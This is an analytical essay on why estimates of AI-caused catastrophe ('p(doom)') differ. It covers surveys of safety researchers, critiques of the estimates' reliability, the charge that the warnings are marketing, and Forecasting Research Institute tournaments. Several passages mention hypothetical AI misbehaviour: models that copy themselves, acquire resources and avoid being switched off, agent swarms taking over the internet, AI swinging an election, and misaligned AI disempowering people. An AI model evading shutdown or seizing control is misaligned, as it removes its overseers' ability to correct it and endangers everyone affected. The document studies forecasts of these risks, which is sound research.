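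Workers elsewhere report much smaller effects. In a survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, the median respondent thought that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR saw reasons to doubt even that. An earlier METR trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, compared how much time programmers thought AI saved them with the measured effect. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks and could use AI on a randomly selected subset. Afterwards they believed that AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. The trial used models from early 2025, so it is not evidence about whether today's tools help, but it shows that people who use a system daily can be wrong about both the direction and the size of its effect.

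METR has been similarly cautious about evidence from inside Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which the company relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers from such surveys. (Answers are calibrated if, for example, things that people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) The chance of an existential catastrophe is harder to judge than one's own productivity, which people can check by timing their work.

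### Whether access goes with higher estimates

If seeing unreleased systems were the main reason for high estimates, the people who see them should give the highest figures. The evidence for each combination of knowledge is thin and covers different outcomes, but it does not fit this pattern:

| Group | Has studied the arguments | Sees unreleased frontier models | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at frontier labs | Yes | Yes | Mean of about 21% from OpenAI respondents in 2021; individual minimums of 10% for extinction in 2026 |
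| MIRI and Conjecture | Yes | Mostly not | Mean of just under 80% at MIRI in 2021; median of 70% at Conjecture in 2023 |
| Capabilities staff at frontier labs | Some | Yes | No representative figures |
| General machine-learning researchers | Few in depth | Mostly not | Median of 10% in 2024 |

The highest figures come from organisations that do not build frontier models. Safety researchers also gave higher estimates than their colleagues in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before anyone claimed to have seen an AI system that could threaten humanity. Access to today's models therefore cannot have caused the gap, though it may have widened it since.

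Capabilities staff are the hardest group to reconcile with the view that access explains high estimates. They see the same unreleased models as their safety colleagues, often sooner, and many are unworried. Some former lab employees laughed at the recent warnings. If evidence inside the labs plainly pointed to a catastrophe, it is hard to see why so many of the people closest to it would have missed it.

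One reply is that working on a system every day is different from studying its long-run risk. An engineer may spend a year making one stage of training more efficient without asking what a much more capable successor would do, just as someone who designs car engines may know little about the climate. Employees may also see only their own part of the work. Field similarly argues that most AI experts specialise in one branch of the subject and have no special knowledge of safety.

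The reply is reasonable, but it also weakens insiders' warnings as evidence. If working on unreleased models does not qualify engineers to judge the risk, that applies to worried engineers as well as unworried ones. Jacob Coxon's three years in pretraining would then add little to his warning, and Hubinger's estimate would carry weight mostly because he has studied alignment, which researchers outside the labs can do too. Access would matter mainly when it supplies a particular fact, such as the pace of research at Anthropic, that other people can combine with the arguments once they learn it.

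## The case that the numbers carry little information

The selection and knowledge explanations both assume that p(doom) estimates can be better or worse informed, but they disagree about whose to trust. A third view is that nobody's estimate deserves much trust, because no one has a sound way of making one. On this view, the gap between 10% and 25% reflects differences between the people who answered, and outsiders can learn almost nothing about AI from it. The best-known defence comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that one set of estimates mostly reflected how much different groups of people "fret about AI".

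### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people shouldn't accept a forecast just because it is stated as a probability. If the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence before taking it seriously. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, since anyone can ignore them, but a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast does have to justify it. For example, if it limited the open release of AI models, it would have to explain the forecast to everyone who benefits from those models. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to convince a sceptic.

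One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, known as a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by around 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has said that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

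A well-tested model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture worldwide. No comparable model exists for AI, because the outcome depends on technological progress and on how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far weaker than those about asteroids, and the estimates would not show whether people could control such a system.

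Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a related complaint using a standard formula that defines risk as the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it, and how vulnerable that value is. In warnings about extinction, the exposure is clear enough, since it includes everyone alive and everyone who might live later. But the hazard is just "AI", a term he thinks is too vague for a claim that calls for precision.

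Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record cannot make up for the lack of past cases or a model. Someone who had called many elections correctly would not persuade anyone that aliens were about to land, they say, and AI extinction is just as unlike the questions on which forecasters have built their records. They add that a record cannot show whether a forecaster habitually overestimates very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, but one never gives an answer below 1%. By their calculation, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

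This calculation makes the bias look harder to detect than it is. Its two forecasters predict different events, most of which are not rare, so luck on the other questions hides the difference between them. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer questions. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. The calculation also matters little for most safety researchers, whose figures are closer to 10% or 25% than to 1%. About 30 questions would usually be enough to show that someone who says 25% is wrong when the truth is 5%. But nobody has even 30 comparable questions about AI catastrophes, which is again the problem of the missing reference class.

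### The argument in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay after the warnings of September 2026, with a new preface, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). They think the latest figures are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They want policymakers to understand that these numbers, unlike almost every other forecast policymakers see, do not come from a validated model or method. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they do not expect safety researchers to stop using probabilities. They also have no objection to quantitative forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

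The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and so allows a person to assign a probability to any event, even one that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that this is possible in principle. They object that other people, and governments in particular, need a reason to adopt someone else's degree of belief, and that nobody has supplied one for extinction by AI.

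A reader who commented under the 2024 essay raised a different problem. A p(doom) does not measure how much any policy would change the risk, which is what a policymaker needs to know. If people were certain to divert an asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but they would still need to divert it. Estimates of asteroid risk avoid this problem by leaving out human action, but estimates of AI risk can't, because people build AI. It is also hard to define a world without safety work, because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Paul Christiano had the same difficulty in 2023 when he tried to estimate the risk without any effort at prevention.

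### Gut feelings and badges

Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figures are among the most widely quoted, told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling," Axios reports. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a percentage hides this. She thinks Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% sounds scientific, as if he knew something the public did not, and gives authority to an otherwise wild claim.

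Her article also shows how easily details get lost. Shendruk describes Hubinger's figure as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, which is six years too early. Sometimes a figure is even attributed to the wrong person. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes a November post in which Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally because of the damage around them. His estimate is probably the source of the 20% that a Ukrainian news site attributed to Christiano that month, since the number, period and outcomes nearly match.

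Isaac King's advice to drop the term "p(doom)" would prevent some of these mistakes. He objects that the term is ambiguous, which people could fix by stating the outcome and deadline every time. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is harder to fix, because even a precisely worded question about extinction by 2100 would have no reference class.

Some critics think the figures reflect group membership more than beliefs about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that among safety researchers a high p(doom) has become "a way to signal one's identity and commitment to the cause." Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* imagines lab employees introducing themselves as "an under 10% guy" or "a 50+ guy", and compares the habit to late-night dorm conversation. It also agrees with Marcus that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields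 where they expect the disaster to begin.

If people gave high numbers to impress their colleagues, they should give higher ones under their own names than in anonymous surveys. The little evidence available does not show this. Rob Bensinger's anonymous respondents gave higher figures in 2021 than most people had published, and the safety leaders' answers in 2026 varied too much to suggest that the group expects its members to give any particular number. But people can absorb a group's expectations so thoroughly that they give the same answer in private, and an anonymous survey would not detect that.

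### The defence of giving numbers

People who defend p(doom) figures argue that nobody can avoid judging the risk. A government that lets companies build ever more capable AI has in effect treated the risk as acceptable, even if nobody has written down a percentage. Refusing to give a number only makes that judgement harder to challenge. Words such as "unlikely" don't help much, because one reader may take them to mean 1% and another 30%.

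How accurate the estimate has to be depends on the decision. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and a government considers the rule worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least half a percentage point. The government would then adopt the rule if the risk is 5% or more, so it matters whether the risk is 2% or 10%, but not whether it is 10% or 25%. A reader commenting on *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* goes further and argues that 2% and 17% call for much the same policies, since either is high enough to justify trying to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude.

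Narayanan and Kapoor consider the figures dangerous because a guess could determine policy for the whole world. When billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify measures as drastic as stopping AI development. A far smaller risk would be enough for anyone who regards extinction as almost infinitely bad. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, because the loss from being wrong is infinite.

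Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that most people can interpret the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They commented that 15% was about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimism. The example supports their point about interpretation, but if Khan had called herself an optimist without giving a number, they would have had no reason to suspect that she meant something so different by the word.

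Giving a range can avoid false precision. Jan Leike's 10–90% clearly shows that he had no firm basis for a narrower answer, and it would still be enough for the hypothetical decision above, because the whole range is over the 5% threshold. But it doesn't help with any decision whose threshold lies inside the range.

### What would show that a figure was wrong

A single outcome can refute a probability only if the probability is close to 0% or 100%, and nobody will be left to check any estimate if humanity goes extinct. If one person puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 5% and another puts it at 25%, they consider a safe outcome 95% and 75% likely. A safe outcome would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.3. That is very weak evidence, and it would take more than 70 years to get. A safe outcome would count heavily, though, against the 99.99% estimate that Axios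 attributes to the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

Forecasts with shorter deadlines are somewhat easier to test. Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Within a year or two, anyone could see that the engineer was wrong. One uneventful year would not refute Shlegeris's 20%, since he considered such a year 80% likely. But if he repeated the estimate every year for ten years and nothing happened, that outcome would have had a probability of only about 11% by his own estimates. Regular short-term estimates would therefore be a better test of a person's judgement than one figure for the century, as would predictions of the smaller failures that should come first.

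Sceptics should also be able to say what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that estimates of the risk could in theory become reliable, but they don't expect this to happen, and they doubt that much evidence could raise or lower anyone's estimate. They want governments to respond better to new evidence, but they don't say what evidence would justify restricting AI development. Until they do, their opposition to such restrictions is about as hard to test as the figures they criticise.

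### Whether "unreliable" means "small"

An unreliable estimate could be too low as well as too high. Suppose someone hears a figure of 10% and decides that the right answer could equally well be 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 50%. The average of those four is about 15%, so this person's estimate should go up. To justify a lower estimate, a critic has to show that the figures are biased upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they are, mostly because of selection and groupthink, but that argument is separate from the one about unreliability and has its own evidence.

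Disagreement among experts does not show that the risk is small either. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* concludes from the December 2024 ESPAI answers that "the field can't agree on anything", because a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. But about three quarters gave at least 1%, so most of them do not think the risk is negligible.

Another reader of the 2024 essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader thought such policies should also have to work if it were high. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive. They leave these reasons aside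 because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom.

Much of the dispute depends on who should bear that burden. Someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else would place it on the companies, just as regulators require a drug manufacturer to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Under that rule, the lack of a reliable estimate would be a reason to wait.

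In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments invest far too little in protecting society from catastrophes, including those that AI could make worse. They think Dario Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents might take over the entire internet at least deserves study. Their main example of underinvestment is pandemics. In 2019 an international report warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. Governments still haven't done most of what expert panels have recommended since 2009. The pandemic estimates had a much better foundation than any p(doom) but little effect on policy, so a more rigorous figure for AI might not have much effect either.

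### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Some critics doubt that the people giving the figures believe them. Wennerberg reports that the technology critic Paris Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" meant to exaggerate what AI products can do and play down more ordinary harms. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology "prophets" of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, Talking Points Memo observed that critics of AI, mostly on the left, dismissed the warnings as an attempt to scare people, though it thought this reaction came too easily.

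Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes several versions of the charge that AI companies benefit from talk of catastrophe. The simplest is that it advertises their products, because a system capable of killing everyone must also be able to improve a customer's business. Another is that articles about extinction draw attention away from plagiarism and water use. The version he considers most popular is that companies want governments to trust only a few large, well-connected firms with AI, which would shut out their competitors.

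AI companies have a commercial interest at stake. According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post for either a disastrous mistake or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Benthall noted that the latest warnings came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares.

Coxon expected the accusation and wrote in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Williamson, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*). Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Fortune, 2026). Denials and endorsements are not strong evidence, because someone taking part in a marketing campaign would offer them too. The money people gave up or risked is more informative. Alexander writes that Coxon probably lost millions of dollars in shares by leaving, and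 that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million.

An approaching share sale also cannot explain warnings given years earlier, though it may explain why a company tolerates or repeats such warnings in 2026. Alexander cites a discussion from October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, in which Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Fortune counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the leading labs since 2023.

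Alexander also claims that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. His evidence does not establish this. ESPAI reaches too few lab employees to compare the two groups, and Hinton, one of his independent experts, worked at Google until 2023. The evidence does show that many researchers with no obvious stake in an AI company take the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

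Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the marketing theory. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they complain that the public debate has treated the warnings as either true or dishonest, when they could be sincere and wrong. The response to Coxon was so unanimous that many people thought someone had organised it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe instead that the summer's hacking incidents had left safety researchers anxious and frustrated by the lack of public attention, and that the resignation gave them a chance to be heard.

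A weaker version of the charge is harder to dismiss. A company can benefit from its employees' sincere fears by hiring people who think AI is immensely powerful and promoting the warnings that suit it. This might help explain why some executives talk about extinction so readily. It does not explain the high figures in anonymous surveys, the highest of which came from outside the frontier labs. It also doesn't easily explain Hubinger's statement that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, since that could discourage investors.

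## What structured debates and forecasting records show

If safety researchers give high estimates because they know the arguments better, thoughtful sceptics who study those arguments should raise their own estimates. People with high estimates should probably also be better at predicting what AI will do over the next few years. If the gap instead comes from selection, or the estimates carry little information, there is no reason to expect either result. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected evidence on both points since 2022.

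### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. Most research on this kind of skill covers geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. The other participants were experts on the threats, including well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank staff who study existential risk in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

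The organisers wanted superforecasters and experts to learn from each other. Participants forecast and discussed the questions in four stages, partly in mixed teams, and wrote explanations to persuade others. They could earn credit for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge, the superforecasters' skill and the incentive of prize money so that participants would converge on good predictions.

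*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a broader category of AI-caused catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for extinction through nuclear or biological weapons, but the difference was much larger for AI.

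Some readers thought the debate had been too shallow to test anything. Astral Codex Ten suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that they could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant complained that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another recalled that his team wrote fewer comments as the tournament went on. Participants who were concerned about AI were not always ready to argue their case either. One who had spent a lot of time on LessWrong admitted that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI progress was hype, and had no explanation prepared for them.

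### A longer debate between fewer people

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group that discussed only AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them, and the organisers expected all of them to give more than 10%.

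The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

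Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
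| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

This definition excludes permanent disempowerment unless nearly everyone dies or the economy collapses. The safety leaders' 25% in 2026 also covered disempowerment and disasters unrelated to AI, so comparing it with the concerned group's 20% understates how pessimistic that group was.

The medians moved slightly closer together, but arguments made during the project explain little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they had lowered their estimates because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which lowered the estimate but did not reflect a much better outlook. Only one cited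 a better understanding of a relevant fact, namely how often other species had died out after humans arose. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's median rose but its mean fell.

Rosenberg and colleagues then checked whether the two sides had misunderstood each other. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for both positions, and each side's account of its opponents' arguments mostly matched the opponents' own. The sceptics argued that extinction would require many unlikely steps, that killing every human is very hard, and that theoretical arguments should not count for much without real examples. The concerned group argued that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right, that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, and that competition makes companies careless. Both sides thus argued that an outcome requiring many steps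 is unlikely, but they disagreed about whether that outcome was extinction or survival.

These results count against the idea that sceptics give low figures because they have not heard the case for high ones. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to turn up if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours with the arguments and found nothing close to that. In Field's much shorter experiment, a few minutes of reading also barely changed experts' views.

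Differences in knowledge could still explain the disagreement. People can summarise an argument without being able to judge it, and years of work on alignment might teach them which arguments to trust in a way that eight weeks cannot. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper understanding may take longer to reach. The organisers had also picked people with firm, opposing views and placed them in two camps, which may have made changing sides harder than forming a view for the first time. The study is therefore weaker evidence about how a machine-learning researcher with no settled opinion would respond.

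### Events that could have changed their minds

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes (events that might change a person's estimate), and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Nearly all would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. An event is a good crux if it is reasonably likely and would change the estimate of catastrophe a lot.

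One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median sceptic thought this 1% likely, and the median concerned participant thought it 25% likely. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant would stay at about 25%. The two medians would still differ by a factor of about 25, even though sceptics had said they wanted this kind of demonstration. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

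A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to an event that would raise that estimate to 1%, because a higher chance would by itself imply a risk above 0.1%. By the same arithmetic, this sceptic can give at most a 0.4% chance to learning something that would justify 25%. Participants' own forecasts could therefore never have shown that the sceptics were likely to adopt much higher estimates, though events might still surprise them.

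Other events would have changed only one group's estimates. Both groups gave a 5% chance that researchers would find a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it accepted. If that happened, the concerned group's median would have fallen to 2%, while the sceptics' median would not have changed. Sceptics would have become more worried if AI had autonomously swung a democratic election, or if it had caused two separate disasters that killed large and growing numbers of people. The disasters would have raised their median to only 1.3%.

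General progress in AI would change either group's forecasts surprisingly little. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the concerned group's median forecast would be 20%, compared with about 24% if it did not. The sceptics' median would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%. Faster US economic growth would not change the forecast of the median member of either group.

Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like its own members would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, Nanda and Shah, halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would have fallen to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not have changed. The sceptics' median would have risen to 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate reached at least 5%.

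This could be sensible, because when people whose judgement one trusts change their minds, it suggests they have learnt something important. It also means that agreement within each camp is partly one opinion repeated, which supports the selection view that colleagues' estimates should not be counted as independent evidence. This applies to superforecasters as much as to safety researchers, since the low figures also came from people who trusted one another.

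### Agreement about the longer run

The two groups disagreed much less about what AI would eventually do. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. One sceptic said their view of the risk would differ substantially for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

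Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population and very low human well-being. The median estimate was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The two groups therefore disagreed partly about timing, and a p(doom) that stops at 2100 leaves out the danger sceptics expected later. But the thousand-year question also covered disasters that billions of people would survive, so the sceptics' 30% does not show that they thought extinction would eventually become likely. Many participants on both sides stressed that they had little confidence in forecasts so far ahead.

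The groups disagreed about the danger of transformative AI as well as its timing. In one question, participants considered a scenario in which economic growth exceeded 15% in some year before 2070, which would be far beyond anything on record and a sign that AI had transformed the economy. The sceptics gave this a 2% chance and the concerned group 43%. Assuming it happened, the sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe was 0.5%, while the concerned group's was 26%, about 50 times as high.

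Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden human extinction improbable. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when humans arrived, and was more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments. Someone who generally distrusts such arguments will not become much more worried after hearing another good one about AI.

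This finding favours selection as an explanation of the gap, because people who trust long theoretical arguments are probably more likely to take up AI safety, a field that began with little else. It doesn't show which outlook is right. It also gives some support to the view that the estimates are not very informative, since two groups of careful people considered the same arguments and their medians still differed by a factor of more than 150. Yet several sceptics did not find their low figures reassuring. One wrote that a 1% risk was high, and another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

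### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions with early deadlines, so participants' near-term forecasts about AI could be checked. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they had given to the actual results on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

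| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Scores reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Scores reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and experts in 2030. If the four results were independent, the ratios in the four rows would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters'. But language models had improved faster than expected across the board, so the four results are closer to a single surprise, which favours the experts by perhaps two to four to one. That is a reason to stop deferring automatically to superforecasters about AI, but a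 much weaker reason to accept the highest p(doom) figures, because these experts had put the chance of extinction at only 3%.

The experts' advantage may also come partly from general optimism about technology. Both groups expected clean energy to advance faster than it did, and the experts overestimated its progress by more. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, against a median forecast of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. If experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, their AI forecasts may have been more accurate simply because AI did advance quickly.

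Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The sceptics' expectation of slow change was therefore right for most subjects but wrong for AI.

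The institute also tested whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The result therefore gives no reason to dismiss either high or low estimates as the work of poor forecasters. It is what one would expect if the low-information view were right, but the test was not very sensitive. The accuracy scores combined questions about AI with others on subjects such as bioweapons and carbon capture, so someone who foresaw AI's progress but misjudged hydrogen prices might get an average score.

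A later comparison of forecasts with real outcomes did not confirm an earlier result that had seemed to favour the low estimates. In July 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported that participants who were better at guessing other people's forecasts tended to put the risks lower, but skill at predicting opinions is a poor substitute for skill at predicting AI. Even a strong correlation between accuracy and low estimates would not have shown that people who can predict benchmark scores three years ahead can also predict extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecasting record could show this.

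### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

The institute now asks a larger group about AI roughly every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves.

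The panel may be repeating the tournament's mistake, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. At least on these measures, lab leaders have leaned in the right direction more than the panel has, but their warnings are about superintelligence, which the benchmarks don't measure.

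Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. This demanding definition of AGI required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A few months earlier, safety leaders had given a median of 2033 under a somewhat different definition. Superforecasters also expected AI to match the best human forecasters sooner than the experts did, although Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling them "bullish". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

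If superforecasters and experts still disagree about extinction, different expectations about the speed of AI progress can hardly be the reason any more. Faster progress might also change sceptics' estimates very little. In 2023, they said that learning AI would transform the economy before 2070 would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 0.5%, still far below the estimates in any survey of safety researchers. People who were wrong about the pace of AI may also be wrong about its consequences, but the benchmark results do not show this.

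The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. These questions will test forecasts made eight years ahead, and the institute plans to check again whether the people who did best on them hold different views about existential risk.
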